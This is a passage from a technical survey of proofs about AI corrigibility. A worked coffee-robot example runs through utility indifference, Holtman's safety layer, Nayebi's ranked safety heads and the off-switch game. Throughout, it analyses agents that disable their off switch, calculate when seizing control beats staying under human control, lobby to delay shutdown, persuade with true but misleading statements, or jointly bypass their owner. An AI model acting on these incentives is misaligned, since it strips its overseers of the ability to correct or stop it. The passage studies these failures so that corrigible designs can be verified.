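| 50 | 0.636 | 3.64 | 9 | 6.36 | disables |

A proof over a bounded horizon, such as five steps, does not cover later steps, and this limitation is more serious than usual for the coffee robot. If a verifier proves that a robot cannot fall down the stairs within five steps, a longer analysis may find a fall at step six, but the result for the first five steps stands. With the coffee robot, the sixth step changes what the robot does at the start, because an optimal policy takes the whole job into account. The proof therefore has to cover at least the full period over which the robot adds up its utility.

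Making presses rarer only means that the specification fails on longer jobs. With a press probability of 0.001 per step, the robot disables the switch if the job takes 106 steps or more, which is less than two hours if a step is a minute. As long as the press probability per step stays above some fixed positive level and disabling the switch loses the same amount of utility, the specification will fail for any sufficiently long job.

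A finite model can also run forever, provided that later rewards count for less, though for richer kinds of system an unbounded horizon can make the question undecidable. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out such a case. An agent earns r per step, multiplies the value of rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, and faces a shutdown probability of p per step. It can also take control permanently, at a one-off cost of C and the loss of one step's reward. The two options are worth

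- staying under human control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))
- taking control at once: γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying is worth about 50 steps of reward, and taking control is worth 99 minus the penalty for doing so. The agent therefore takes control if the penalty is less than 48.75 steps of reward. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the limit falls to about 3.7. With γ = 0.5, the agent stays even if there is no penalty and the chance of shutdown is one half per step. A short-sighted agent passes the check because, like a robot with a short job, it has little future reward to lose.

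Saklakov assumes that taking control always works and that the press probability, p, is constant. Another part of the same analysis gives reason to doubt the second assumption. If the humans know that the agent would gain by taking control, they have a reason to shut it down first, so p depends on what the check finds rather than staying fixed.

### Checking many worlds at once

Nobody knows the press probability exactly, so a proof for one value is of limited use. *Parametric* model checking keeps the probability as a symbol. For a fixed policy, the tool returns a formula for the policy's value, and the verifier solves for the parameters at which one policy overtakes another. If q is the press probability per step, the robot leaves the switch alone in a five-step job when 10(1 − q)⁵ > 9, which holds for every q below about 0.0209. For six steps the limit is about 0.0174. The sixth step made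 a difference at q = 0.02 because 0.02 lies between these two limits.

These formulas quickly become unwieldy. Volk and colleagues report that even for a cut-down First Orchard with 90 states, the formula for the chance of winning is very large. Storm can avoid writing out the formula by checking directly whether a whole region of parameter values meets a specification, or by dividing the parameter space into regions that pass and regions that fail. Comparing policies one by one also takes more work as the number of choices grows. The coffee robot has two policies, but a model with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has about a billion.

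A coarser method gives each probability a range. Volk and colleagues let each face of the die come up with a probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The best chance of winning was 0.43 under the least favorable probabilities in those ranges and 0.80 under the most favorable. For the switch, the verifier compares the lowest value of working normally with the highest value of disabling. If the press probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15, working normally is worth between 8.5 and 9.5, so the check cannot rule out disabling, which is worth 9. A range from 0.05 to 0.09 passes, because working normally is then worth at least 9.1.

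The robot acts on its own estimate of the press probability, so the range has to cover every estimate it might come to hold, including mistaken ones.

### Running two copies side by side

An ordinary model checker can also test a hyperproperty, such as the requirement that runs with the same outside circumstances have the same presses. The verifier builds a model with two copies of the robot and its kitchen, so each state of the model is a pair of states, one from each copy. The copies share everything outside the robots' control, such as the owner's mood and whether the coffee machine works, but each robot chooses its own actions. The requirement then applies to single states of the combined model, and the checker searches for one with a press in only one copy.

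If the owner decides to press and only the first robot has disabled its switch, the stop signal arrives only in the second copy, and the checker returns the two runs as a counterexample. The check works only if both copies share the same chance events. If each owner decided independently whether to press, with probability 0.2, the signal would arrive in only one copy on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of mornings, even if neither robot touched its switch.

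Without the shared parts, doubling the model squares the number of states, so a million states become a trillion pairs.

### The number of states

The number of states is the main practical limit on model checking. A model with twenty yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ states, or about a million, which a laptop can handle. A model with a hundred features, which a description of an office could easily need, has about 10³⁰ states, too many for any computer to list.

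Saklakov cites results on how hard the calculation is. A computer can solve an ordinary MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with each added feature. If the agent sees only part of the state, planning is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method.

Several techniques can make large models manageable. *Decision diagrams* store repeated patterns once. Volk and colleagues used one to represent nearly 45,000 transitions in the game First Orchard with 946 nodes. The saving depends on regularity, so an irregular world may hardly compress. *Bisimulation* merges states that behave alike, and it reduced the model of the same game by 95 per cent without changing the results. But it can merge two states only if they match on everything the specification mentions, so the details of the switch and its wiring have to stay.

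*Abstraction* goes further and leaves out detail that the verifier considers irrelevant, which is risky for this question. If a specification says that no policy can reach a bad state, a simplified model may safely contain extra options, because they can only add violations. But if the specification is about *optimal* policies, extra options can also hide violations. Suppose a simplified floor plan contains a shortcut that doesn't exist, and the robot could use it to deliver the coffee before its owner can press the switch. In that model, working normally is worth 10, which beats the 9 from disabling the switch, so the robot passes the check even though it disables the switch in the real building. A safe abstraction has to underestimate the value of working normally and overestimate the value of disabling the switch.

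A verifier checking a trained policy can save memory by building only the states that the policy reaches. The tool COOL-MC, introduced in *COOL-MC* (2022), combines Storm with reinforcement learning and does this by querying the policy for its action in each state as it builds the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares such methods with checking the entire environment. Checking the entire environment runs out of memory sooner, and it gives only bounds on what any policy could do there, so it does not verify the trained policy.

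*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a simulated intensive-care unit. The model is small enough to check exactly, so the tool can compute firm limits on the outcomes any treatment policy can achieve and verify properties of learned policies. None of these studies concerns shutdown, but the same method could test whether a trained coffee robot ever disables its switch in a model of the kitchen. It would not measure how much the robot would gain by doing so, because a Markov chain of its behaviour doesn't contain its utility function.

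### What to expect from an ordinary goal

Several theorems suggest what such a check would return if nobody had designed the utility function with the switch in mind. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best known. It starts with a finite MDP without rewards and examines what optimal policies do as the reward function varies. A reward function here gives each state a number, and shuffling those numbers among the states produces a family of reward functions. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, within each family, at least as many shuffles favour the first as favour the second.

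The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. At a fork between two options, A and B, A must contain a copy of B, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns everything the agent could bring about after B into something it could bring about after A. If, in addition, the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking A or B there, A is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate. Turner and colleagues admit that this symmetry requirement is hard to satisfy.

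Their main result requires less, but it applies only to agents that maximize average reward over an endless run. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, such as resting in one state forever or going round a loop. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares any states with the other outcomes that could be best for some reward function, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any one particular resting state. Shutdown is usually a resting state without an exit, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid it entirely.

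Suppose a robot can choose freely between being off forever and resting in any of three other places, and all four states have different rewards. If those rewards are shuffled among the states, being off has the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles, so staying on is optimal in the other three quarters. With 99 other places, being off has the highest reward in only one shuffle out of a hundred. The coffee robot's model has just two final states, delivered and off. Swapping their rewards makes being off optimal, so each outcome is optimal in one of the two shuffles.

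The count therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the model also records where the robot was when it stopped, "off" becomes many states, and the set of "on" outcomes may no longer contain a copy of them. Averaging over an endless run makes any one-off loss irrelevant, including the 1 unit that the coffee robot gives up to disable its switch. The checker may therefore pass a robot with a short job even though, under the theorem, its goal would be among those that favour avoiding shutdown.

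Turner and colleagues proved the result only for optimal policies in finite MDPs, although they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also note that designers choose reward functions deliberately, so some shuffles are more likely than others in practice. Saklakov overstates the theorem by saying that almost every reward function leads to avoiding shutdown, with exceptions of probability zero. In the example with three other resting places, the exceptions make up a quarter.

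Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the result from optimal policies to a broader class of decision rules. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that "tends to" in their theorem still describes a pattern across goals, not the behavior of any fixed agent. A verifier therefore still has to run the check on the particular utility function.

The earlier theorems by Benson-Tilsen and Soares do apply to a fixed utility function. In their model, the agent uses resources to act in different regions of the world, and some actions produce more resources. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, and a plan there recovers the resources it uses and yields others that let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy includes acting in that region. The same is true for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere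 is greater than the most it could lose there. The coffee robot's rule similarly compares a gain in one place with a loss in another.

Shutdown fits less well into this model because the agent is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's death by stipulating that it loses all effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, but they call such solutions somewhat ad hoc.

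### How much the theorems predict

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices would be rational for it. He finds that the odds of it choosing to promote its own survival are no better than even. But he also finds that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires and to prefer options that give it more choices later. Preferring such options may also promote survival in a particular decision, but Gallow insists that the two are different.

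Gallow also distinguishes between something being useful to an agent and it being rational for the agent to pursue it, which people often conflate. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much of his time. This is a good objection to predicting the coffee robot's behaviour from p(V − S) without looking at c, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

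*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorems fail to establish the strong claim needed for arguments about existential risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic but notes that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, and make substantial assumptions about the situations the agent faces. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent with a random utility function chooses between sets of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one option offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it.

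This partly supports the claim about survival. A destroyed agent is left with only the lottery that results from doing nothing. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving removes none of its options. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely if ever have this form, because most actions rule something out. Disabling the switch, for example, makes the coffee late. The robot gains the option of certain coffee but loses the chance of coffee on time, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney's result then can't predict the robot's choice without information about how much it values punctual coffee.

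## Proofs for utility functions that compensate for shutdown or rank obedience first

Ordinary goals often fail the checks described above, so several researchers have designed utility functions that account for the off switch. Some fully compensate the agent for the utility it loses when someone shuts it down. Others leave that loss uncompensated but give obedience so much weight that no task can make up for disobeying. Both approaches come with theorems, and the coffee robot is a simple way to show what they cover.

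### Paying for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong's remedy was to change the system's utility function so that it is indifferent to whether the explosion happens. The designers must be able to read the function and add a correction to it, but they don't need to understand the rest.

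Let u be the original utility function and X an event with two outcomes, here "press" and "no press". Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within a group, U₁ is the average utility of the worlds with a press and U₀ the average of those without. The corrected function v equals u in worlds without a press. In worlds with a press it is

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

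The correction subtracts the utility the agent expected from a press and adds the utility it expected from carrying on. Under v, the expected utility is U₀ whether or not there is a press. Armstrong proves that the probability of a press then has no effect on the agent's decisions before X.

For the coffee robot, U₁ is 0 and U₀ is 10, so a press is now worth 10, as in the first table's case where shutdown is worth 10. Whatever the probability of a press, working normally is worth 10 and disabling the switch is worth 9, so the correction removes the incentive to disable it.

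The theorem assumes that the agent cannot influence X. An owner's decision to press a button doesn't meet this assumption, since the robot can talk to her or cut the wire. Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant. If the agent worked out that one outcome was impossible, the correction would also require dividing zero by zero. Armstrong doesn't claim that indifference makes a system cooperative. A system that values its own destruction as highly as a successful betrayal may still betray people, but it has no reason to disable the detonator first.

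### Keeping the payment up to date

A fixed payment fails when the robot's prospects change, as the earlier example of a delay showed. If the coffee machine breaks, the best the robot can make may be instant coffee, worth 5. Working normally is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, while a guaranteed press of the button is worth 10, so the robot would accept a loss of almost 4 to get someone to press it.

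Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment depend on what the agent has done. Their agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone presses the button, and then acts again. The designers supply the normal utility function U_N and a second function, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. Without a press the agent receives U_N. After a press it receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

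If someone presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press, a] + f(a), which equals E[U_N | no press, a], its expected utility if nobody does. So an action is worth E[U_N | no press, a] regardless of how likely it makes a press. In the example with the broken machine, the compensation falls to 5 and the robot has no reason to seek a press. The robot also shuts down properly after a press, because f(a) doesn't depend on what it does next, so only U_S can affect its choice.

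The same equation makes the agent behave exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will ever press the button. This is why the robot in the earlier example builds a device that presses the button on mornings when the machine is out of order. For the same reason, it places no value on a working switch.

Suppose a shortcut saves 0.1 but cuts the button's wire. The designers try to discourage this by setting U_S to −1,000 if the robot keeps going after its owner presses the button, and to 0 if it stops.

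| Route | Without a press | U_S after a press | Payment f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

The robot takes the shortcut. A penalty of a million would make no difference, because the compensation would rise by the same amount. For the same reason, the agent described earlier would leave the button off a helper to save one screw.

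Soares and colleagues consider this harder to repair than the problem with the device. Reasoning about what an action causes, instead of what it is evidence for, might stop an agent from building such devices, but compensating the agent for any loss of U_S is central to the method. They add that a later version by Armstrong avoids this failure, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

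Armstrong had considered self-modification in 2010. He expected an AI system to replace one indifferent utility function with another indifferent one unless it had some special reason not to, but he warned that this was not automatically true. The shortcut shows that keeping the correction would not be enough, because the robot loses its off switch without changing its utility function.

### Holtman's safety layer

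In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) aimed to close this gap with a layer that designers can add to the utility function of any utility-maximizing agent. The running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns it 1. The people will press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

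In Holtman's simulations, the unmodified agent obeys the button but lobbies for a later press whenever it can. If each lobbying action delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody presses the button during the factory's 25-step life. If designers raise the reward for each electric car after the press to 1.5, the agent still lobbies for delay. At exactly 2 it doesn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. Designers would have to know the right reward before starting the agent, so Holtman, following Armstrong's later work, has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself at the moment of the press.

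The main theorem is that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Holtman claims that the resulting agents meet all five criteria listed by Soares and colleagues, and a sixth. Unlike the robot that takes the shortcut, they also have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. This incentive is the most direct answer to the finding that indifferent agents let their shutdown mechanism decay.

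The word "non-hostile" excludes universes with forces strong enough to break the layer, such as a capable attacker. Holtman leaves open how an agent should degrade after a partly successful attack. The model covers sub-agents, new machinery and changes to the reward function, but not changes to the discount factor. The simulated agent doesn't learn, because it can already predict its toy universe perfectly. A proof about such an agent doesn't show that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the kitchen will calculate the right balancing amount. Holtman also cites a later paper of his that describes an agent that provably meets all the criteria but is still less corrigible than people would like.

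*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes a related approach, describing a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without losing performance. According to an account on the Alignment Forum, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, the agent first gets the ability to reject updates without penalty, so its "Shutdown" button becomes a "Please Shut Down" button. The method then uses the reward that the agent predicts for each action if it rejects every update. For the coffee robot, the predictions are 10 for working normally and 9 for disabling the switch. Because the agent can reject updates this way, the prediction is also well defined, which avoids Armstrong's division by zero. But on these predictions alone, the shortcut would still score higher, by 10.1 to 10, so any protection for the wire has to come from another part of the goal.

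### Putting obedience before the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins by proving that no single ordinary reward function meets all five criteria in every environment with three features: a shutdown action after which the reward is 0 forever, a "rewire" action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest real one, and catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive. The agent will not shut down if continuing is worth more than 0. It will rewire its rewards, because that earns more than any plan that leaves them unchanged. It will also go through the catastrophic states if a valuable resource lies behind them.

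This result does not rule out a compensating reward for shutdown, because it fixes the reward after shutdown at 0, and that is the number Armstrong adjusts. Nayebi's solution replaces the single reward with five "heads", separate scores for separate requirements, but the agent maximizes their weighted sum, which is again one number per round. In the newest version, published in February 2026, Nayebi responds to this objection by arguing that the gaps between the weights keep the task reward from outweighing the safety heads. That solves the problem for shutdown, but by the same argument as before, the agent would still have an incentive to take an action that replaced the whole sum with a large enough constant. The theorems do not cover this case, because their game has no such action.

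In this version of the off-switch game, each side sees only part of the situation. The assistant sends the human a message, then either disables the switch and acts, waits for permission, or turns itself off. If it waits, the human replies either "on", which lets the action go ahead, or "off".

The table applies the five heads to the coffee robot with weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The task head must stay between −B and B. Here B = 1, so coffee is worth 1 instead of 10, and the delay from disabling the switch subtracts 0.1. The last two columns show weighted points.

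| Head | Score before weighting | Weight | Waiting | Disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or turning itself off | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| Switch access | minus the change in how likely the switch is to work, as the agent sees it | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of other goals, such as keeping the power on | 3 | 0 | −3 |
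| Task | usefulness to the human | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 12.8 | −11.1 |

The low-impact head extends an earlier method for limiting side effects, *attainable utility preservation*, to agents that don't know the exact state of the world. Let c_min be its mildest penalty other than zero. The value −1 used here makes the penalty all or nothing. With α₁ to α₅ for the weights, the theorem requires

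- W1: α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, here 8 > 6.5
- W2: α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅, here 4 > 2.5
- W3: α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅, here 3 > 2.

By Theorem 1, every optimal policy then waits whenever it can, keeps the switch working, sends only true messages, avoids unnecessary impact and otherwise pursues the task. The proof replaces one bad choice at a time. The worst result of waiting is 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, and the best result of not waiting is −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, so switching to waiting always gains at least 3. Replacing a lie with the truth also gains at least 3, and avoiding an unnecessary impact gains at least 1. These guaranteed gains are the *margins* Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃. The proof doesn't assume that the human replies sensibly, because the first four heads can outweigh anything that happens in the task.

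### What the single-round theorem allows

None of the three conditions includes α₂, the weight of the switch-access head, because the proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch. That assumption fails if the robot asks for permission to fetch coffee, gets it and then takes a shortcut that cuts the switch's wire. The utility function would still discourage the shortcut, because a broken switch loses 5 points and the shortcut gains only 0.01. This is an advantage over the payment scheme, though the theorem doesn't cover this case.

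The heads are also not in a strict order of priority. With these weights, a lie loses 8 points by turning +4 into −4, while a broken switch loses 5. If the robot could keep the switch working only by lying, it would let the switch fail.

The self-preservation incentive remains too, because the weights make disobedience a bad way to gain from survival but don't remove the gain. The waiting robot scores 13 if the owner says "on" and 12 if she says "off". With a press probability of 0.2, it expects 12.8, so certain survival would add 0.2. That is 2 on the original scale, the same as for the unmodified robot.

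The robot can still try to avoid shutdown by choosing what to say. In the last step of Nayebi's proof, the agent picks the remaining truthful message with the best expected result for the task, given how the human responds. "The coffee is nearly ready" may be true and may also persuade the owner not to press the button. In the newest version, Nayebi replies that the low-impact head blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. One of the goals suggested for that head is whether shutdown is reachable within a set number of steps. But the formula takes the maximum over everything that people might do, so it measures whether someone could press the button, not how likely they are to do so.

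Obedience alone doesn't make the robot useful either. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 to a human and stopping it is worth −1, but the human approves everything. The human still gets −2 even if the robot waits for approval and tells the truth. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt, vigilance (the human stops harmful actions) and caution (shutdown is not harmful on average).

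### How much error the bound tolerates

Theorem 2 covers an agent that has learned the heads imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest difference between the learned utility and the true one, and ε_ctrl the amount of true utility that the agent loses by not following the best policy. A failure means that the agent doesn't wait, lies or has an avoidable impact. The bound is

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

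With margins of 3, 3 and 1, C is 5/3, so a total error of 0.03 gives a failure probability of at most 0.05. When the total error is 0.6 or more, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative.

The utility in the example can range from −21 to 13. If the whole error of 0.03 came from the model, the learned utility could differ from the true one by at most 0.0075, or about 0.02 per cent of that range. This limit must hold for every possible history, including those that never came up in training. The abstracts of both versions describe the error as mean-squared, which is a much weaker condition. The learned utility could be wrong by 10 in one history out of a million, such as one in which somebody tries to switch the system off, and correct in the rest. The mean-squared error would then be only 0.0001, but the largest error would be 10 and Theorem 2 would give no bound.

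Designers can enlarge the margins by choosing other weights, but multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help if the errors in the heads stay the same, because the weighted errors also grow tenfold. The low-impact head is the hardest to handle, since if its mildest penalty is −0.1 instead of −1, condition W3 requires α₄ to be more than 20 times α₅. In the newest version, Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step, which penalizes trivial changes too heavily, or ignoring impacts below a threshold, which leaves small changes unpenalized.

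### More than one round

When the game lasts several rounds, disobeying now may bring rewards later. The margin in one round therefore has to exceed anything the agent could gain afterwards. Let γ be the discount factor, and let B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ be the largest possible size of one round's score, here 21. Later rounds can change the total by at most

ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1 − γ).

Theorem 3 requires all three margins to be larger than ε₀. The smallest margin is 1, so 42γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, which requires γ < 1/43. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is then about 1.02 steps, so the agent gives almost no weight to anything after the current round.

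For c_min = −1, the requirement can hold only if γ < 1/9, whatever the weights. Nayebi's proof gives a looser limit of γ < 1/3, or an effective horizon of 1.5 steps, on the grounds that designers can raise α₄ to enlarge the third margin. However, α₁, α₂ and α₃ must stay above α₄, so they must rise with it, and all four add to B_max. B_max is therefore more than 4α₄, while the third margin is less than α₄. The requirement therefore implies 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which gives γ < 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a cup of coffee that arrives five steps later counts for less than one fifty-thousandth of its value. The newest version of the paper keeps the requirement unchanged.

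For larger discount factors, Nayebi proposes reward clipping, which caps the size of rewards, but gives no calculation. If the same cap K applies to the total score in every round, no margin can exceed 2K, and ε₀ is 2Kγ/(1 − γ), so the requirement still fails whenever γ is 1/2 or more. To avoid this, the cap would have to be tighter for later rounds than for the current one.

A small discount factor loosens the theorem's failure bound, which contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. If γ = 0.01, a violation in the third round changes the total by only a ten-thousandth as much as one in the first, so even a tiny error in the total can allow one. With the example weights, a failure bound of 0.05 over three rounds requires a total error of at most about two millionths, compared with 0.03 for a single round.

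Theorem 3 has two further parts. One concerns a "control meter", which runs from 0 to 1 and represents a gradual loss of human control. In a run without failures, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T) over T rounds. Over ten rounds, this bound allows the meter to exceed 0.5 with a probability of almost 99 per cent. The other part guarantees a benefit to the human only if the worst safe outcome is worth at least B, the most that any outcome can be worth, and even then the formula allows no error.

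The theorem handles the copy without a button by defining the action that creates new agents so that each one inherits the five heads. This guarantees obedient successors as long as the agent creates them only through that action. A robot that can write a program and start it on another computer could create a successor that way instead, and the designers would have to identify and block that route. Nayebi also proves that if someone overwrites the heads, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave.

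### What the heads actually measure

In the first version, Nayebi suggested ways to estimate all five heads for existing language models. For example, deference could be estimated from the probability a model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness from retrieved facts and tests in the style of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In the newest version, Nayebi describes the results as independent of architecture and not a ready-made solution for current language models, and leaves methods for learning the heads to future work. Neither version reports an experiment that estimates ε_model or ε_ctrl. In workshop slides, Nayebi writes that the acceptable failure probability depends on the deployment.

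In the theorem, a message in a small formal language is true if it matches the actual state of the world and the assistant's observation. Nayebi notes that this is not universal truth. A language model that scores well on a benchmark of common misconceptions may still misreport whether the coffee machine works, because the benchmark doesn't test what a robot tells its owner about the robot's situation.

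"Switch access" is harder to measure because the head uses the agent's own beliefs. If the robot doesn't know that the wire runs under the carpet, it sees no change in access when it drives over the wire and cuts it. The score stays at 0, and the agent has followed its utility function correctly. The head also penalizes change in either direction, so a robot loses as many points for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues, however, want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

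A learned version adds another possible mistake. Suppose the training data labels the switch as working whenever its indicator light is on. The learned head may then track the light instead of the switch, which gives the right answer in every kitchen where the two fail together. Cutting only the wire to the switch would then leave the score unchanged. Theorem 2 covers this case as a large ε_model, but someone has to discover the error before they can put the right number into the bound.

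## Proofs for agents that are unsure of their goal or have gaps in their preferences

Compensation schemes and ranked heads give the agent a definite utility function with extra terms for the off switch. Other researchers drop the assumption that the agent knows its utility function, or that it can rank every pair of outcomes. Either change can lead an agent to leave its switch alone without compensation for shutdown. But the theorems depend on what the agent believes, how it chooses and how the people around it behave, which a verifier would have to confirm for an actual system.

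### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether it may act. It tries to maximize the human's utility without knowing what that utility is. Suppose the robot believes that coffee is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because she may be trying to quit. She knows which is true.

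- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits. Because the owner stops it only when the coffee would do harm, guaranteed survival would lower the robot's expected utility from 6 to 2. For the ordinary coffee robot, guaranteed survival raised expected utility by 2.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If u is the utility of the action, waiting for a rational human is worth the average of max(u, 0). If the robot doesn't wait, it can get only the larger of 0 and the average of u. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever u could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the robot must be uncertain about the utility and must treat the human's decision as evidence about it. Such a robot also has no incentive to switch itself off.

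### A human who makes mistakes

If the robot is certain that coffee is worth 10, and its owner wrongly presses the switch 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so the robot again has an incentive to bypass her.

Let q be the robot's probability that coffee is good, and e the probability that the owner makes the wrong decision, in either direction. Waiting is then worth 10(q − e) and acting is worth 10(2q − 1), so waiting is at least as good as acting when

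e ≤ 1 − q.

The robot prefers waiting to acting as long as its owner errs no more often than it would by acting alone. At q = 0.6, it tolerates an error rate of up to 40 per cent. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot stops deferring once q rises above 0.95. A robot that sees her enjoy her coffee every morning may pass that threshold within weeks, without any change to its code.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a similar threshold for a robot whose belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their human approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), so she makes more mistakes when little is at stake, and a larger β makes her less reliable. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

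|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With β = 3.4, the human makes the wrong decision about 5 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10. A robot that expects the coffee to be worth 2 then waits for her decision if its uncertainty, σ, is at least about 3.7. If further evidence reduces σ to 3, the robot acts without her. If the value it expects, μ, is far enough below zero, it switches itself off instead of asking.

Both calculations assume that the robot loses nothing by asking. At q = 0.96, waiting for an owner who never errs is worth 9.6 and acting is worth 9.2, so a robot that loses 0.5 by asking will act on its own.

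To apply the theorem, a verifier would have to show that the system represents uncertainty about what its owner wants, treats her decision as evidence about that, and keeps its confidence below the threshold for as long as it operates. The proof about confidence would have to account for everything the system might learn and for the owner's actual error rate. The verifier would also need a separate proof that the system stops when it decides to obey, since Carey and Everitt treat deciding and stopping as two events.

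### What the human doesn't know

The theorem also assumes that the robot has no relevant information that the human lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. One of their examples is a software assistant that writes code to delete files. It can run the code at once or ask. The assistant sees whether it has written code of type A or type B, and the human sees which version of the operating system she has. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

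| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to approve only when the version is 2.0. This earns 6/6 = 1 on average.

If she can see the full version number, the best plan changes to one where the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which she approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. If the assistant always asked, she would have to give one answer per version without knowing the type of code, and the best average would be 7/6. When it asks only about B, she can tell the type from being asked. Giving the human more information therefore makes the assistant defer less often.

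The human gains from this by the measure in the table. Garber and colleagues are still concerned because the payoff function may leave out things she cares about. They also prove that the assistant may defer less when it is given less information, or when it can send more messages but still cannot report everything it has seen.

If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human knows, or if the assistant can report them in full, then in at least one optimal plan it always asks the human. For the coffee robot, the verifier would have to show that before the owner decides, she receives everything relevant that the robot's sensors record and can understand it. Garber and colleagues also assume that there is only one round, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that the human is rational, and that both sides share the same payoff. The verifier would have to check those assumptions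 too.

### Several robots

Agrawal and colleagues prove that robots that each defer when alone will also defer as a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because deference can fail when the values combine in other ways.

For example, suppose two robots can lift a table, one at each end. If only one lifts, the result is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If both lift, the result is always worth 10. The owner chooses the worse option 5 per cent of the time. When the other robot is off, waiting is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.05) = 5.5 and lifting is worth 2, so each robot waits.

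If the other robot is going to lift anyway, lifting with it is worth 10. Waiting is worth only 9.6, because the owner may wrongly stop the robot when the other one's lift would turn out badly by itself. Both robots lifting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The pair can still bypass the owner even though each robot would pass a check on its own. A verifier would need to model every other agent that affects the value of the robot's action.

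### Three theorems about the button

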